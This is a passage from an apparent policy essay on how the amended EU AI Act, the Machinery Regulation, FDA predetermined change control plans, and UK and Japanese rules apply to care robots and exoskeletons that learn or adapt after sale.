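The EU's AI Act sets additional duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties and moved the Machinery Regulation into a part of the Act where they do not apply directly (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

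| Date | What starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | A robot that carries meals |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed uses | A companion robot that reads emotions from faces |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for products that need outside assessment | A therapy exoskeleton with an AI safety function |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | A non-medical robot with a learned collision-avoidance system |

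For most care robots, the AI Act's high-risk duties therefore apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act set for products. They apply from December 2027 only if a robot does something on the Act's separate list, such as recognising emotions. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, but only if their own rules require assessment by a notified body, so a feeding arm in the lowest medical device class would be exempt from the high-risk duties.

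Two provisions of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are directly relevant to adaptation. The first requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's output distorts what it learns next. Qin and colleagues' robot is vulnerable to this because its own rough handling can make a diner appear not to mind force. The second lets a system change after sale without a new assessment if the maker described the change in advance.

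Of these rules, the Commission must copy only the one on feedback loops into the Machinery Regulation, but the Regulation has its own version of the second rule. Under it, a change counts as a *substantial modification*, which requires a new assessment, only if the maker did not plan it, it raises a risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. An unplanned change that made a robot arm slower to respond to a refusal might not meet the third condition, because a new guard would not fix the problem.

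The amendment also gives makers of medical robots a reason to avoid improvements. If they sell even one unit of a high-risk model before August 2028, they can keep selling that model without the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A maker with a safer version ready might delay its release to avoid a new assessment. For robots that learn in use, it is unclear when learning counts as a design change.

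### Planned changes in the United States

The FDA lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get approval for future changes along with the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make the changes in it without a new application for each one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

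Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. For a therapy exoskeleton, these parts might be as follows.

1. The maker may retrain the software that detects the start of a step, to include people who walk more slowly. Maximum torque stays the same.
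2. Each version must detect at least 98 per cent of steps in recordings that the developers have not used, including recordings from people with severe weakness. It must then pass supervised trials. If it fails, the old version stays in use.
3. Earlier detection may help weak users but could also trigger a push when someone only shifts her weight. The maker explains how its tests would reveal this, and how the change might interact with others in the plan.

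Under the guidance, the maker should also state whether people or software will introduce each change, and whether every device will receive the same one. The guidance therefore allows for a device that adapts to one patient. But each change has to be specific enough to test, and "the robot will learn what each user prefers" is too vague. The maker would have to list what the robot may learn and prove that the tests detect a bad result.

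These plans cover only devices that need FDA authorisation. Companion robots and exempt eating aids do not need a plan, so their makers can change the software without asking the agency first.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

Great Britain's 2008 machinery rules implement an EU directive that has no provisions on self-evolving behaviour and that the EU is about to replace. Northern Ireland continues to follow the relevant EU law, according to the foreword to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). A learning robot could therefore face stricter rules in Belfast than in Liverpool, though many makers will build to the EU rules so they can sell in both markets. In 2023, the British medical device regulator agreed principles for change plans with its American and Canadian counterparts.

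Japan has had its own system for approving planned changes to medical devices since 2020. It was also an early user of ISO 13482. In 2014 Panasonic obtained certification to that standard for Resyone, a bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair. Because this design avoids lifting the person, it is much easier to certify than a robot that carries people.

### Which kinds of adaptation fit

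Tuning within fixed limits fits all these rules. If a feeding arm may adjust its pause between bites only within a tested range, the maker can present that range as a product feature. European law would treat the adjustment as planned behaviour, and an American maker could include the range in the original application instead of writing a change plan. The maker still has to show that every permitted combination of settings is safe, since a short pause may be harmless at low speed but dangerous at high speed.

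The rules also allow central updates, provided the maker plans them and tests each version before release. The FDA's system suits them particularly well. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to consider foreseen updates in the first risk assessment and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. This log would help investigators after a bad update. Under Europe's medical device rules, a maker with a notified body's certificate must submit substantial changes for approval. Monthly updates are possible under such rules only if the changes are small or the testing is largely automatic.

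Continuous learning in the home fits badly with the Machinery Regulation unless the learning is confined to a few settings. The Regulation does not ban it, but a maker must prevent learned changes that could be hazardous, and can hardly guarantee this for a neural network that keeps learning. Where the state of the art cannot meet a requirement, the maker need only come as close as possible. A maker should not rely on this exception for a robot that touches people's faces, since the state of the art also includes robots that don't keep learning.

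None of these rules directly favours co-optimisation or separate objectives. The AI Act's requirement for representative training data comes closest, since a robot trained with one cooperative simulated partner has not been trained on a representative population. However, the requirement applies to data sets, and a robot that learns by trial and error in a simulator may not have a data set in the usual sense. The Commission could settle this for machines by stating that simulated people count as training data.

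### Objections from makers, unions and patients

Makers complain mostly about duplication. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery, which it estimated would save a typical small company up to €600,000 in the first year, but objected that medical devices still face both the AI Act and their own rules. The amendment partly addresses this objection by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. It also requires guidance by August 2027 on reducing the burden. Exoskeleton makers do not yet know which duties will be removed.

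industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, argues that moving machinery out of the stricter part of the EU's AI Act removes safeguards. Social Europe's article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* makes a similar case. Supporters of the change reply that the duties have only moved. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes the aim of the change as reorganising the obligations, but accepts that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* likewise says that manufacturers still have the compliance work to do.

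The unions have a stronger case on the definition of a safety component. The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes AI that its provider intends solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. That distinction may work in a factory, but in care, the maker of a feeding robot could class the timing of bites as convenience, although bad timing can make someone choke. The Commission could close this gap by requiring makers to consider what happens when a convenience feature goes wrong.

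These arguments are mostly about factories and compliance costs, and care recipients have different concerns. Disability campaigners have long demanded "nothing about us without us", which here would mean a say in which risks a standard accepts and whose bodies its limits protect. The Machinery Regulation's preamble calls for standards to take account of the UN convention on disability rights. But standards committees work slowly, and taking part takes time and money that patient groups often lack. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would also make it easier for smaller companies to take part. Patient groups need similar help, as well as a new pain study that includes people who are old, ill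 or disabled.
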